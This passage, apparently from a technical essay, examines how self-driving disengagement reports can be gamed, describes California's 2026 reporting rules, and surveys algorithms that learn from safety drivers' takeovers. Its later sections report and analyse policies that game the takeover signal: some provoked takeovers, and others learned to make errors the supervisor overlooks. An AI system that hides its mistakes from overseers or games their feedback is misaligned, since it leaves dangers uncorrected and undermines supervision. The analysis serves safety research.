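A company can tell its drivers to take over whenever they see an ambulance or a school bus, which increases $P$, or to wait until a collision is imminent, as Uber did before the Tempe crash. It can also have them drive the hardest junctions manually from the start. Aurora's cars covered 39,729 test miles on public roads in 2019, and people drove about two-thirds of them.

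After a takeover, a company can simulate what would have happened without it. If the simulation shows no collision, the company can decide that the takeover wasn't necessary for safety and leave it out of its disengagement count. This can remove nearly all takeovers from the count. In Waymo's study of its Phoenix fleet, simulation predicted contact after fewer than one takeover in a thousand.

The Phoenix figures also suggest how many takeovers a legal definition can exclude. They imply at least one takeover about every 230 miles in 2019, while Waymo reported one disengagement every 13,219 miles in California that year. The roads were different, and many of the Phoenix takeovers were probably routine. But if Waymo's California drivers took over as often as those in Phoenix, the company reported at most about one takeover in 60.

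**Testing elsewhere.** California's reports excluded testing on private roads, in simulation and in other states. They also excluded systems below SAE Level 3 and cars operating under a deployment permit, the licence for commercial service. Claims Journal noted that Arizona and Florida had become testing hubs partly because they had no disclosure rules. A company could therefore test its least reliable software in Phoenix and bring only a more reliable version to California. A company's reports may also contain very little. In 2019 Tesla reported one 12-mile automated drive around its headquarters and no disengagements. Goytia (2026) reported in *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* that the company then recorded no automated test miles in California for six years in a row.

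This example shows how much the score can change based only on how a company reads the definition. If a fleet drives 100,000 miles in a year and its safety drivers take over 500 times, two companies could classify the same takeovers as follows.

| Reason for takeover | Number | Broad reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break, shift change or end of route | 300 | not reported | not reported |
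| Driver was uneasy and took over early | 120 | reported | not reported |
| Car was stuck behind a parked vehicle | 40 | reported | not reported |
| Car made an error, but simulation shows no collision | 32 | reported | not reported |
| Car made an error, and simulation shows a collision | 8 | reported | reported |
| **Total reported** | | **200** | **8** |
| **Miles per disengagement** | | **500** | **12,500** |

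The second score is 25 times as good as the first and would have put the fleet level with Waymo and Cruise in 2019, even though the cars, roads, drivers and the eight errors that would have led to a collision are the same in both cases.

### Gaming and honest differences

Both companies in the example could be reporting honestly. One might report every uneasy takeover because its engineers want to study them, while the other might believe that the law requires reports only of real dangers. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things. Apple went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019. A change in what Apple counted or tested seems a more likely explanation than a hundredfold improvement in its driving.

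A company games its disengagement count when it chooses its method for the effect on the score. Its figures at least track its own progress if it decides which takeovers count before the cars go out and keeps to that rule when the results are bad. They no longer do so if it decides case by case afterwards, or moves its weaker software out of state before the reporting year begins. An outsider who sees only the final number cannot tell which of these the company did. Memos, driver instructions and the full takeover log could show it, but companies did not have to publish them.

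Pete Kelly of the research firm LMC Automotive suggested that policymakers specify when a safety driver should and shouldn't take control. This would make disengagement counts easier to compare, but I think a driver who has one second to prevent a crash should not have to check whether the rules call for a takeover. Regulators could instead let drivers take over whenever they like and standardise which takeovers the company reports.

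Vogt proposed that companies and regulators instead review large amounts of raw video to understand the reasons for disengagements. Continuous video would also show the errors that nobody corrected.

### Why caution worsens the score

Urmson told an interviewer that measuring by disengagement rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel pressure and hesitate. Drivers may feel this pressure without any order from a manager if they know that the company publishes the rate and that each takeover makes it worse.

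The signal-detection model from the attention experiments gives a rough estimate of how many more dangerous errors drivers miss when they become reluctant to take over. Suppose a driver with a sensitivity of 3 meets 10,000 ambiguous moments, ten of them dangerous. A cautious driver who takes over in 6.7% of the harmless moments makes about 680 takeovers and misses 0.7 of the ten dangerous errors on average. If the same driver takes over in only 1.2% of the harmless moments, takeovers fall to about 125 and missed errors rise to 2.3. Miles per takeover therefore improve more than fivefold, even though the driver misses over three times as many dangerous errors.

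A driver who waits before acting has less time to correct the error. In the lane-drift example, a driver had 1.1 seconds to correct the milder steering error. Half a second spent hoping that the car will correct itself uses up nearly half of that.

A company can improve its disengagement score by avoiding difficult situations, just as a learning algorithm can if it is rewarded for distance driven before a takeover. But the company can also influence the safety driver who decides when to take over, which the algorithm can't do.

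Publicity adds to the pressure to keep disengagement rates low. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog used the 2025 reports to argue against a robotaxi service planned by Uber and Nuro, pointing out that Nuro had driven fewer miles and had a higher disengagement rate than in 2024. Comparing a company with its own previous year is fairer than comparing it with a competitor. But the rate could also have risen because Nuro moved to harder streets or told its drivers to be more careful, and the prospect of such criticism gives companies a reason to avoid both.

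### What researchers learned from the reports

The descriptions of individual disengagements were more useful than the score. Favarò, Eurich and Nader (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles' Disengagements*, analysed the California reports from 2014 to 2017 for trends, the average distance driven before a failure, and what triggered the disengagements. They had to assemble this from what they call fragmented data, which led them to list several shortcomings in the regulations.

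*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018) covers a similar period, with data on 144 vehicles, 1,116,605 automated miles, 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. It attributes 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning systems that perceive the surroundings and decide what the car should do. This suggests that most recorded takeovers followed errors by the learned software rather than, say, a broken sensor. The figure depends, however, on the companies' own explanations and on which takeovers they chose to report.

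They also concluded that automated vehicles had between 15 and 4,000 times as many accidents per mile as human drivers, depending on the manufacturer. This seems to overstate the difference, since ordinary drivers leave many minor accidents unreported. The automated vehicles' totals come to about 38 accidents per million miles, within the range of 36 to 50 measured directly for human ride-hail drivers.

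The ratio in these data, about 127 disengagements per accident, could be used to predict accidents from disengagements only if it stayed the same across companies and over time. The ratio also depends on which disengagements a company reports. In the example above, the fleet had 25 disengagements per simulated collision under the broad reading and one under the narrow reading.

The trend in a single company's disengagement rate is somewhat more informative, provided its rules, roads and drivers' habits stay the same. Waymo's rate fell by about a factor of ten between 2015 and 2019. Better software probably explains some of that drop, but it's impossible to tell how much from the published figures.

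### The rules of April 2026

The rules that California approved on 28 April 2026 ended disengagement reporting, which the DMV's draft from a year earlier had still included. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the industry collectively opposed expanding disengagement reporting and argued that other measures had a more direct connection with safety, and the department agreed. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that commenters had asked for the new category to replace disengagements. The companies that would have to report the new count therefore helped choose it. That doesn't make it a bad measure, but it is a reason to examine the definition.

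The new category is the *dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure*. The dynamic driving task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, watching the road and responding to it. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines such a failure as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of that work on a sustained basis. The definition includes cases where the system's driving is degraded or inhibited.

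A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to such a failure, whatever a later simulation predicts about the outcome. This closes one of the old loopholes. Each report gives the date, time and coordinates, and describes the cause in plain language under set categories such as software, hardware, weather or the actions of other road users. The DMV can also ask for technical data from up to 30 seconds before the event.

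Companies now have to supply other data as well:

| Data | What companies report | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by test drivers in response to a failure | Monthly |
| Mileage | Miles each vehicle drove in automated mode | Monthly |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more | Monthly |
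| Immobilizations | Driverless cars that stop and need help, including how long they were stopped and whether they blocked emergency vehicles | Monthly |
| Collisions | The full federal crash report for each crash in California | On the federal schedule |
| Traffic violations | Notices issued by police officers | Within 72 hours of receipt, from 1 July 2026 |

The duty to report system failures, mileage, hard braking and immobilizations began 120 days after the rules took effect. If the rules took effect on the day of approval, the duty began on 26 August 2026, and the first full month of data would be September. The last annual disengagement reports cover testing only up to November 2025, so several months of testing seem to be covered by neither system.

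The DMV gives two main reasons for the change. First, disengagements often happened for routine or discretionary reasons, and the department wants figures that reflect real performance problems instead of "conservative safety practices". Second, it says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. That seems to conflict with the old legal definition, which covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. Perhaps the department was describing the way cautious companies had interpreted the rule. If so, a clearer definition might have solved part of the problem without a new category.

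### Whether companies can game the new count

The new rule is an improvement because it removes much of the penalty for caution. A safety driver who takes over early because a cyclist looks unsteady has not responded to a system failure, so the company does not have to report the takeover, and it does not count against the published record.

The company decides whether a takeover followed a failure or was a precaution, and an early takeover often leaves no evidence of which it was. If the driver brakes two seconds before the software would have had to, nobody knows whether the software would have braked. The company could run a simulation to find out, but it may prefer just to record the takeover as a precaution.

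The word "malfunction" is even more open to interpretation. A failed sensor is clearly a malfunction. When a learned policy steers towards a kerb, it is less clear whether it has malfunctioned or reached a limit of its design, because every component may be intact and the policy may be running exactly as its developers trained it. In Tempe, Uber's software followed its design when it discarded Elaine Herzberg's past positions each time it reclassified her. If an alert operator had taken over in time, a company that wanted a low disengagement count could have argued that nothing had malfunctioned.

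The DMV has grounds for a broader reading. The definition covers whether the system can drive reliably, includes degraded performance, and is accompanied by a list of possible causes that includes "actions of other road users". On that reading, a car about to hit a pedestrian is failing at its part of the driving. If companies adopt different readings, their counts will differ as they did before, and the DMV may have to use its power to request data on individual events to settle which reading applies.

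Some of the old problems have barely changed. Companies can still choose easy roads, although the coordinates show where failures occurred. A car that gets stuck behind a taco truck doesn't count as immobilized if it has a safety driver, because that category applies only to driverless cars. A less attentive driver still produces a better record, because when the driver misses an error that ends harmlessly, there is no takeover and the company has no system failure to report.

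The hard-braking data are more difficult to manipulate because a machine can apply the threshold without anyone judging whether the braking was necessary. Companies must also report what object the system identified as the reason for braking, or that it recognised none, which should help to identify needless stops. But the threshold misses hard braking on slower streets, and a car that fails to brake produces no event. Uber's car slowed by only about 5 mph between its highest recorded speed and the last reading before it hit Herzberg, too little to count as a hard-braking event.

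Reported failures can also affect a company's application to test without a driver, not only its place in a newspaper ranking. The company must first cover at least 50,000 miles with a driver, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and its application must include the previous year's system failures. The rules set no maximum for these failures. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the DMV has wide discretion over what is sufficient. A company that reports failures broadly may therefore worry about looking worse than a competitor that reports them narrowly.

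The rules for trucks partly cover testing outside California. Up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles can come from other states, but only if the company supplies the same kinds of data for them. A company that tests cars in Arizona and doesn't use those miles in an application still doesn't have to tell California about its failures there.

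## Algorithms that learn from a supervisor's interventions

A takeover log contains much more information than a disengagement count. It records when the safety driver stopped accepting the policy's driving and what the driver did instead. Some algorithms train the policy on this information, so the safety driver teaches the policy as well as keeping the car safe. The 2018 lane-following trial used a very simple version of this, in which the reward ended at the takeover.

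The algorithms differ in which moments they learn from. Suppose, for simplicity, that a policy chooses an action every half second. On a straight street, it steers slightly too far right at 0, 0.5 and 1.0 seconds. By 1.5 seconds the car has drifted about a third of a metre towards the kerb. The supervisor takes over, steers left for a second and hands back control.

### Imitating the correction

In *behavioural cloning*, a network learns to copy recorded human driving. People rarely drift towards kerbs, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. If the network drifts slightly, it soon reaches situations that were not in the recordings and makes bigger mistakes. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) write in *RLIF* that the accumulated error can grow with the square of the length of the drive.

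DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is an algorithm that Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell published in 2011. It collects human answers in the situations that the policy itself gets into. In each round, the policy and an expert share control, and the expert gives the right action $a^h$ for each state $s$ the car visits. The algorithm adds these pairs to a growing dataset $D$ and retrains the policy on all of it:

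$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(s,\,a^h)\in D} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s),\, a^h\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, and $\ell$ measures how far its action is from the expert's. In the kerb example, DAgger would record the expert's answer every half second, including "keep straight" at the moment the error began.

That is excellent data, but it's hard to get from a person in a car. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* that DAgger uses a weighted coin toss at each step to decide whether the car carries out the expert's action or the policy's. The car therefore responds to the person's steering only some of the time, which feels like a lag and may make them overcorrect. In their experiment, the human's share of control started at 85% and had fallen to about 44% by the fifth round. The DAgger policy became less stable in the later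 rounds, and they suspect that the quality of the human's actions had dropped.

Human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger) lets the person decide when to take over and keep full control until handing it back. It uses the same update rule but adds to $D$ only the actions taken while the person is driving. In the kerb example, it records the left turn from 1.5 seconds onwards. These data teach the policy how to recover from a drift, but not what to do instead of the three actions that led to the takeover. For that, HG-DAgger relies on ordinary human driving recorded beforehand, which came to 10,000 actions in the experiment.

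Kelly and colleagues tested the policies on a real car with simulated obstacles. The cloned policy had one collision and left the road six times in about a kilometre. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once over a similar distance, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that this is too little driving for statistical confidence. The person whose corrections trained the policy used a second steering wheel and set of pedals, while a separate safety driver acted as the safeguard and monitored the car throughout.

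HG-DAgger also uses takeovers to estimate where the policy is safe. The policy is a group of networks, and the algorithm measures doubt by how much they disagree. It records the doubt at each takeover and averages the last quarter of these values to set a threshold. In simulation, the collision rate was 12 times higher when the car started in states above the threshold than in states below it. But a modest increase in the threshold made dangerous areas look safe, and a supervisor who habitually took over late would probably raise it. Kelly and colleagues say that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the human can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

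### Penalising the takeover

A late correction can also be a bad example to copy. Luo and colleagues describe a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A policy that imitates this driver learns to brake at the last moment, when it should learn to avoid the situation. Their algorithm, RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback), therefore learns from the decision to take over and doesn't need the correction to be good.

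The reward $r_t$ is −1 if the supervisor takes over at the next step and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

In the kerb example, the −1 goes to the action at 1.0 seconds, which led directly to the takeover. If steering left at that point would have satisfied the supervisor, the best available value there is about 0, and the action at 0.5 seconds receives almost no penalty. If every action at 1.0 seconds would have led to a takeover, the best value is −1, and the action at 0.5 seconds receives a penalty of $-\gamma$. With enough experience, the penalty moves back to the last moment when a better action was available.

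The penalty for an intervention doesn't show which action would have been better. The policy has to learn that by trying alternatives or from the supervisor's own driving, which RLIF keeps in the same dataset. In a real car, each failed attempt may require the supervisor to take over again in time.

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on simulated walking, hopping and hand-control tasks, with another trained policy as the supervisor, and on a real robot arm supervised by a person. None of the tests involved a car. They scaled the simulation scores so that a strong reference policy gets 100. On the hopping task, with a supervisor that could score only about 15, RLIF scored 108 and HG-DAgger 25. On a pen-turning task with a nearly expert supervisor, the gap was much smaller, with RLIF at 88 and HG-DAgger at 73. The robot arm learned within 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time.

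The theory behind RLIF limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one:

$$V^{*}-V^{\text{learned}} \;\le\; \min\big\{V^{*}-V^{\text{judge}},\; V^{*}-V^{\text{driver}}\big\} + \frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

$V$ is the true long-run reward, which the algorithm never receives. $V^{\text{driver}}$ describes the supervisor's own driving, and $V^{\text{judge}}$ describes the standard of driving that the supervisor uses to judge the policy. $\delta$ is how much worse than the supervisor's choice an action must look before the supervisor steps in, and $\epsilon$ is how often the learned policy's choices differ from the supervisor's. A clumsy driver with good judgement can therefore train a good policy. But the proof assumes that the supervisor judges each action as the policy chooses it and, like the HAIM-DRL theorem, does not account for reaction time.

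### Rating actions without a reward

An algorithm can also learn by comparing the human's action during a takeover with the one the policy proposed, instead of copying the correction or penalising the takeover. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) introduced HACO, an algorithm of this kind. HACO raises the value $Q$ of the human's action, lowers that of the overridden one, and spreads these values to other states without using any reward.

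*Proxy value propagation*, or PVP, is a simpler successor that Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, describe. It gives the two actions fixed target values of +1 and −1. Training minimises

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a^h)-1)^2 + (Q(s,a^n)+1)^2\big]}_{\text{steps where the human has control}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a'))^2\big]}_{\text{all steps}}$$

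where $a^n$ is the policy's overridden action and $s'$ is the state that follows $s$. The policy then chooses the action with the highest $Q$.

At 1.5 seconds in the kerb example, steering left gets +1 and steering right gets −1. The second part of the formula carries values back to earlier steps. The action at 1.0 seconds led to a state whose best action, the human's left turn, is worth +1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, drifting into that state is therefore worth about 0.99. The policy learns what to do near the kerb, but this step doesn't penalise it for drifting there.

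| Moment | What happened | HG-DAgger | RLIF | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 s | Policy steered right | Not recorded | 0, or a share of the later penalty | Value carried back from later steps |
| 1.0 s | Policy steered right | Not recorded | −1 | About +0.99 once the correction has its value |
| 1.5 s | Human steered left, policy wanted right | Copy the left turn | 0 | Left +1, right −1 |

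A policy could even gain by causing takeovers. Li and colleagues noticed this in HACO and added a separate penalty for doing so. When they removed the penalty, the car learned to drive straight toward the edge of the road, where the human had always taken over, and it completed no test routes alone. Peng and colleagues describe a similar failure in early experiments that gave a reward of +1 for every human action. The policy learned to keep the human in control by misbehaving constantly.

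PVP has no separate penalty for takeovers, but its policies don't seem to have learned to rely on them. In one simulated driving task, the human drove for 37% of the training steps, and the finished policy completed 86% of unfamiliar routes alone. Success fell to 22% when the algorithm did not carry values back to earlier steps.

HACO's results are less consistent. The table compares test success in the two papers, which both used the MetaDrive driving simulator. IWR is an imitation method that gives extra weight to data from takeovers.

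| Method | Success in Li and colleagues | Success in Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 4% | 5% |
| IWR | 64% | 47% |
| HACO | 83% | 14% |
| PVP | not yet published | 86% |

Li, Peng and Zhou worked on both papers, so unfamiliarity with HACO can't explain its drop. The human used a steering wheel in the earlier experiment and a keyboard in the later one, and HACO seems to have been trained only once for the later paper, compared with three times for the original. Whatever the reason, the outcome evidently depends a lot on the conditions in which a person gives corrections, so a ranking based on one or two supervisors isn't very reliable.

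PVP also removes exploration noise, because people found a noisy policy tiring to monitor. In the CARLA simulator, a version with random actions completed 20% of routes, compared with 73% without them, and participants said it was hard to respond when the car suddenly swung towards the roadside. The human's reaction time limits both how well this kind of learning works and how safe it is. H-DSAC, which Li and colleagues in Tianjin ran on campus roads, extends PVP by estimating a range of outcomes for each action instead of a single value.

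### Learning from stored takeovers

The algorithms above update a policy while a person supervises it. More recent work often collects the takeovers first and then retrains a large driving model on them. This keeps the policy fixed during the drive and lets engineers decide afterwards how to interpret each takeover.

*Preference methods* turn a takeover into a comparison between the human's path $y^+$, which the model should prefer, and the model's own path $y^-$. A common version, direct preference optimisation, minimises

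$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|s)}{\pi_0(y^+|s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-|s)}{\pi_0(y^-|s)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before retraining, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts. In the kerb example, training makes the curve to the left more likely and the path into the kerb less likely.

TakeAD, by Deqing Liu and colleagues, applies this idea to driving models over repeated rounds of simulated takeovers. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that TakeAD has a driving score of 71.4 out of 100 on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short simulated routes, and completes 41% of the routes without a violation. In the same comparison, SimLingo, a model with no takeover training, scored 84.8 and completed 65% without a violation. The starting model can therefore matter more than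 how researchers use the takeovers.

Gao and colleagues started from SimLingo, which writes a short description of its next manoeuvre before it plans a path. Their method, TakeVLA, uses the last second before each takeover as well as the correction. That second contains no good steering to copy, so the researchers label it with words instead, such as "Stop now to avoid a collision", and rely on the model's learned link between words and driving. In the kerb example, the images from 0.5 seconds onwards would carry a warning about the drift. The researchers then train the model in simple reconstructions of the takeover scenes, penalising collisions and departures from the expert's path.

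After three rounds, the driving score had risen from 84.8 to 89.7, the success rate from 65% to 74%, and the average time to collision (the time until impact if nobody changed speed) from 7.23 to 8.08 seconds. These results came from simulation, and the "expert" was a program that could read the exact position of every vehicle and took over when, for instance, it predicted a collision within one second. The results therefore don't show how well the method works with a tired or hesitant person.

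Ren and colleagues used 11,162 segments of real human takeovers from production cars in three Chinese cities. For each moment, their software assembles about 130 possible paths, including the deployed model's own plans, random variations on them, and the human's correction moved earlier by up to 2.5 seconds. A second network, which scores the paths, learns to favour what people did in normal driving and to mark down what the car did in the six seconds before each takeover. The researchers replace the recorded path as the training target only within those six seconds, and only if another path scores clearly higher.

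Moving a correction earlier can make it worse. In the kerb example, applying the supervisor's left turn at 0 seconds would push a centred car towards the opposite side of the lane. Ren and colleagues show real cases in which a shifted path leaves the drivable area, so the scoring network needs the model's own plans as alternatives.

They tested the retrained model in 587 difficult scenes that software had reconstructed from real takeovers.

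| Training | Scenes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Deployed model, no retraining | 70.9% |
| Copying the recorded takeovers | 75.3% |
| Full method | 81.6% |

Copying the takeovers directly made the car slightly worse at two of the five kinds of scene, those where other cars cut in and those where it had to pass an obstacle with oncoming traffic. The full method improved all five. Although the training data came from the road, the test was a simulation in which, as in Waymo's first replays, other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does.

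Ren and colleagues also tried a TakeAD-style comparison that treats the recorded takeover as the preferred path. The model trained this way succeeded in 76.3% of scenes, slightly below the 77.2% they got without any preference training. They attribute this to the recorded path, which starts just before the takeover and so includes the mistake that led to it, making it a poor example to prefer. The model's rejected plan is also uncertain evidence, because the car never drove the rest of it.

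### When the takeover comes late

In the kerb example, the policy might start to correct itself at 1.5 seconds, just as the supervisor takes over in response to what the car did at 1.0 seconds. An algorithm that penalises whatever the policy was doing at the takeover would then penalise the correction.

Li and colleagues found strong signs of this problem in HACO. With a constant penalty for each takeover, the trained car learned to stay at its starting point and never moved. They replaced the constant with a cost that depends on how much the policy's action $a^n$ and the human's action $a^h$ differ in direction:

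$$C = 1 - \frac{a^n \cdot a^h}{\lVert a^n\rVert\,\lVert a^h\rVert}$$

Each action can be written as a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration, with left positive. If the human chooses (0.6, 0.2) and the policy had chosen (−0.6, 0.2), the penalty is 1.8. If the policy was already correcting with (0.5, 0.3), close to the human's action, the penalty is only 0.02. With this penalty the car completed 83% of routes, although Li and colleagues ran the constant-penalty version only once. The formula compares the direction of the two actions but not their strength, so a left turn with both numbers a tenth of the human's would incur no penalty and might still hit the kerb.

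That change keeps a good action from being blamed but doesn't identify the bad one. Methods that use the seconds before a takeover try to identify it, and the evidence for them is fairly consistent. In the first round of TakeVLA, labelling the second before the takeover raised average time to collision from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds, though it hardly changed the success rate. RoG-DAgger, by Zhong and colleagues, also starts from SimLingo. It calculates a path and speed for each moment before a failure, because the same warning may call for different steering at different moments. Without this data, its success rate dropped by 5.6 percentage points.

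Deciding how far back to look is harder. Ren and colleagues' model succeeded in 75% of scenes when the only earlier correction available started half a second sooner, and in 81% when the available corrections started up to 2.5 seconds sooner. Drivers' actual delays vary a lot. In the Gothenburg experiment, more than five seconds typically passed between a driver's first surprise and first steering, so a fixed one-second window would miss most of that hesitation. A network that picks the offset for each scene is a more plausible remedy, provided it has been trained on enough good driving to identify when the correction should have started.

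### When the supervisor misses an error

If nobody takes over at the kerb, HG-DAgger records nothing. RLIF records a reward of 0, the same as for good driving. Peng and colleagues state that driving without a takeover matches the human's preferences, and they assume the supervisor is always attentive.

Their results don't fit that assumption very well. The simulated car crashed about 77 times in 40,000 training steps under supervision. A person who drove the whole time crashed 39 times in 30,000 steps, so at that rate the supervisor probably caused around 19 of the 77 crashes while driving. In the other nearly 60, the supervisor presumably took over too late or not at all.

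Random misses do limited damage to learning. If a supervisor misses a fifth of the drifts towards a kerb, RLIF still penalises the drift by 0.8 on average, and the policy can learn to avoid it. But if the supervisor never notices a certain kind of error, its average penalty is zero and training will not remove it. People's misses are often systematic, because they overlook errors that look like normal driving or that happen when they have stopped watching.

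The simulated supervisors in the RLIF experiments had only mild faults of this kind. At each step, they had about a 5% chance of overlooking a clearly bad action, independently of the step before, so an error lasting three steps would go unnoticed about once in 8,000 times. A driver looking at a phone, however, misses every step for several seconds.

Learning from stored logs has the same weakness. Ren and colleagues use the recorded path as the training target except in the six seconds before a takeover, so an error that the driver missed elsewhere in the one-minute recording becomes an example of normal driving. None of these algorithms can identify an error that did not affect the supervisor's behaviour. Zhong and colleagues avoid the problem during part of their data collection because their simulator automatically detects every collision and red-light violation. A real car can detect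 an impact but has no complete record of its near misses.

### When the takeover was unnecessary

A needless takeover teaches the policy to avoid something it was doing well. Luo and colleagues tested the extreme case, supervisors who took over at random. RLIF's score fell from 88 to 43 on the pen-turning task with a nearly expert supervisor, and from 103 to 19 on the walking task with a poor one. The hopping scores fell much less, so the harm from bad timing depends on the task.

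Takeovers that come too early can also deprive the policy of useful experience. Zhong and colleagues compared rules for triggering an automated takeover by checking whether each rule first fired within the two seconds before a collision. A rule like TakeVLA's, which assumes that everyone keeps a constant speed, first fired in that window in 50% of the drives that ended in a collision. Zhong and colleagues' own rule fires only when normal braking would no longer be enough to avoid a collision but some other manoeuvre still would. It first fired in that window in 65% of those drives, and it produced far fewer alarms on drives without a collision.

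Retraining with a TakeVLA-style takeover rule, but without TakeVLA's practice stage, gave the model about three times as much takeover data as RoG-DAgger did. Its success rate was still 67%, the same as with no retraining, while RoG-DAgger reached 73%. The two methods differed in more than the timing of takeovers, but removing the new takeover rule from RoG-DAgger lowered its success rate by 7.7 percentage points, more than removing any other component.

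A safety driver shouldn't wait to take over until braking is no longer enough. Waiting may produce the most informative data, but on a road it uses up the time the driver needs to prevent a crash. As with disengagement reports, it makes more sense to let drivers take over freely and sort the takeovers afterwards. The driver in the 2018 trial could do this with the *undo* command. Ren and colleagues do it statistically, and their method left unchanged about two-thirds of the paths recorded before takeovers. When they removed the limits on replacement, it changed 78% of the paths and performed slightly worse.

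Frequent help can also hide how well the policy drives alone. In *UniIntervene++*, the agent that assists a robot arm regularly withholds help for a short period to see how well the arm performs without it. A human can still take over during these periods, which would also be necessary in a car.

### Learning not to alarm the supervisor

An algorithm that penalises takeovers aims at safety only indirectly. Its total penalty is $E(1-\kappa) + P$, where $E(1-\kappa)$ is the number of dangerous errors that the supervisor catches and $P$ is the number of unnecessary takeovers. The same sum determined a company's disengagement score in California when the company reported every takeover. The policy can lower the penalty by making fewer errors or by making errors that are harder to notice.

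Suppose a policy can pass parked cars in two ways. If it passes close by at a steady speed, it creates ten dangers in a thousand passes, but the supervisor catches only four because the driving looks smooth. If it swings out early and wide, it creates one danger in a thousand passes, which the supervisor catches, but the unusual movement also causes eight needless takeovers. RLIF would train the policy to pass close by because that earns four penalties instead of nine, even though it leaves six dangers uncorrected and the wide pass leaves none.

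The algorithm keeps whatever behaviour leads to fewer takeovers, which can include bad driving that the supervisor fails to notice. This can happen without any intention to deceive. Luo and colleagues rule the problem out in their theorem by assuming that the supervisor is more likely than not to object to any action that is clearly worse. In their experiments, the learned policy got worse when they gave the supervisor poorer judgement, which suggests that the assumption matters.

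No experiment here shows a real car learning to hide its errors, but weaker versions of the problem have appeared. The parked car in the HACO experiment avoided penalties without learning to drive, though this may have happened because blame was assigned at the wrong time. HACO's successful policies drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions, which Li and colleagues attributed to the human supervisor usually intervening by slowing the car down. That fault is fairly harmless, but it shows a policy learning a supervisor's habits along with their judgement.

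A second signal that doesn't depend on the supervisor would help. Peng and colleagues suggest adding a simple penalty for dangerous events and using constrained learning to keep it low when human demonstrations are poor. A test car with lidar could at least record how close it came to other road users, whether or not anyone took over. Independent measures are just as important for evaluating the result. Ren and colleagues counted a scene as a success only if automated checks found no collision with a vehicle, obstacle or kerb. A policy that had only learned to look calm could have done well on a count of takeovers, but it would have failed these checks.

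## Two-person crews, attention monitoring and operator rules

An algorithm can't learn from a danger that nobody noticed, so test fleets need other ways to keep such misses rare. In November 2019, twenty months after the Tempe crash, AVSC published a guide to the industry's methods, with contributions from Daimler, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Uber's self-driving division. SAE International then added material from the guide to its own road-testing guidance, *J3018* (2020), which it also upgraded from an information report to a recommended practice.

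AVSC doesn't sort its measures by effect. The last column below is an inference from the experiments on takeovers and attention.

| Measure | What AVSC recommends | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Three years' driving experience, no serious traffic violation in the past three years, a drug test, and interviews to find people who expect failures | Fewer misses |
| Briefing before a trip | Tell the crew what has changed in the software and what it still can't do | Shorter delay and fewer misses |
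| Fault-injection training | Practise takeovers from a system that fails on purpose | Shorter delay |
| Second crew member | At least two people on board in early testing | Fewer misses |
| Breaks | 15 minutes after every two hours of automated driving | Fewer misses |
| Limits on distraction | No personal devices, headphones or food, and no talk except about operating the car safely | Fewer misses |
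| Attention monitoring | A monitoring system with live alerts, or regular review of its recordings | Fewer misses with alerts, otherwise only a record |
| Debriefing | Document every unplanned takeover and its outcome | Only a record, and not of misses |

AVSC's guide is voluntary. Koopman argues in his blog, Safe Autonomy (2024), that companies should conform to J3018, which also covers workload, the choice of routes and the response to incidents. SAE International advises companies to keep auditable procedures and recordings good enough to analyse a crash. In 2021 AVSC announced that the certification company TÜV SÜD had audited how the developer Argo AI selected, trained and oversaw its test drivers. Such an audit can establish that a company has sound procedures and follows them, but not how many errors its drivers miss.

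AVSC concedes that there is no definitive research on shift limits for safety drivers, and refers companies to federal limits in other kinds of transport. Those limits are eight or nine hours of flying for pilots, 11 hours of driving for truckers and 12 hours for train crews. For someone who watches rather than steers, the two-hour break rule probably matters more than the length of the shift.

The limit on conversation has a drawback, because drivers who chatted with a voice assistant in Cockram and colleagues' experiment felt less sleepy afterwards. Uber's early crews talked constantly, but about the road, which was a good compromise.

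### Practising failures

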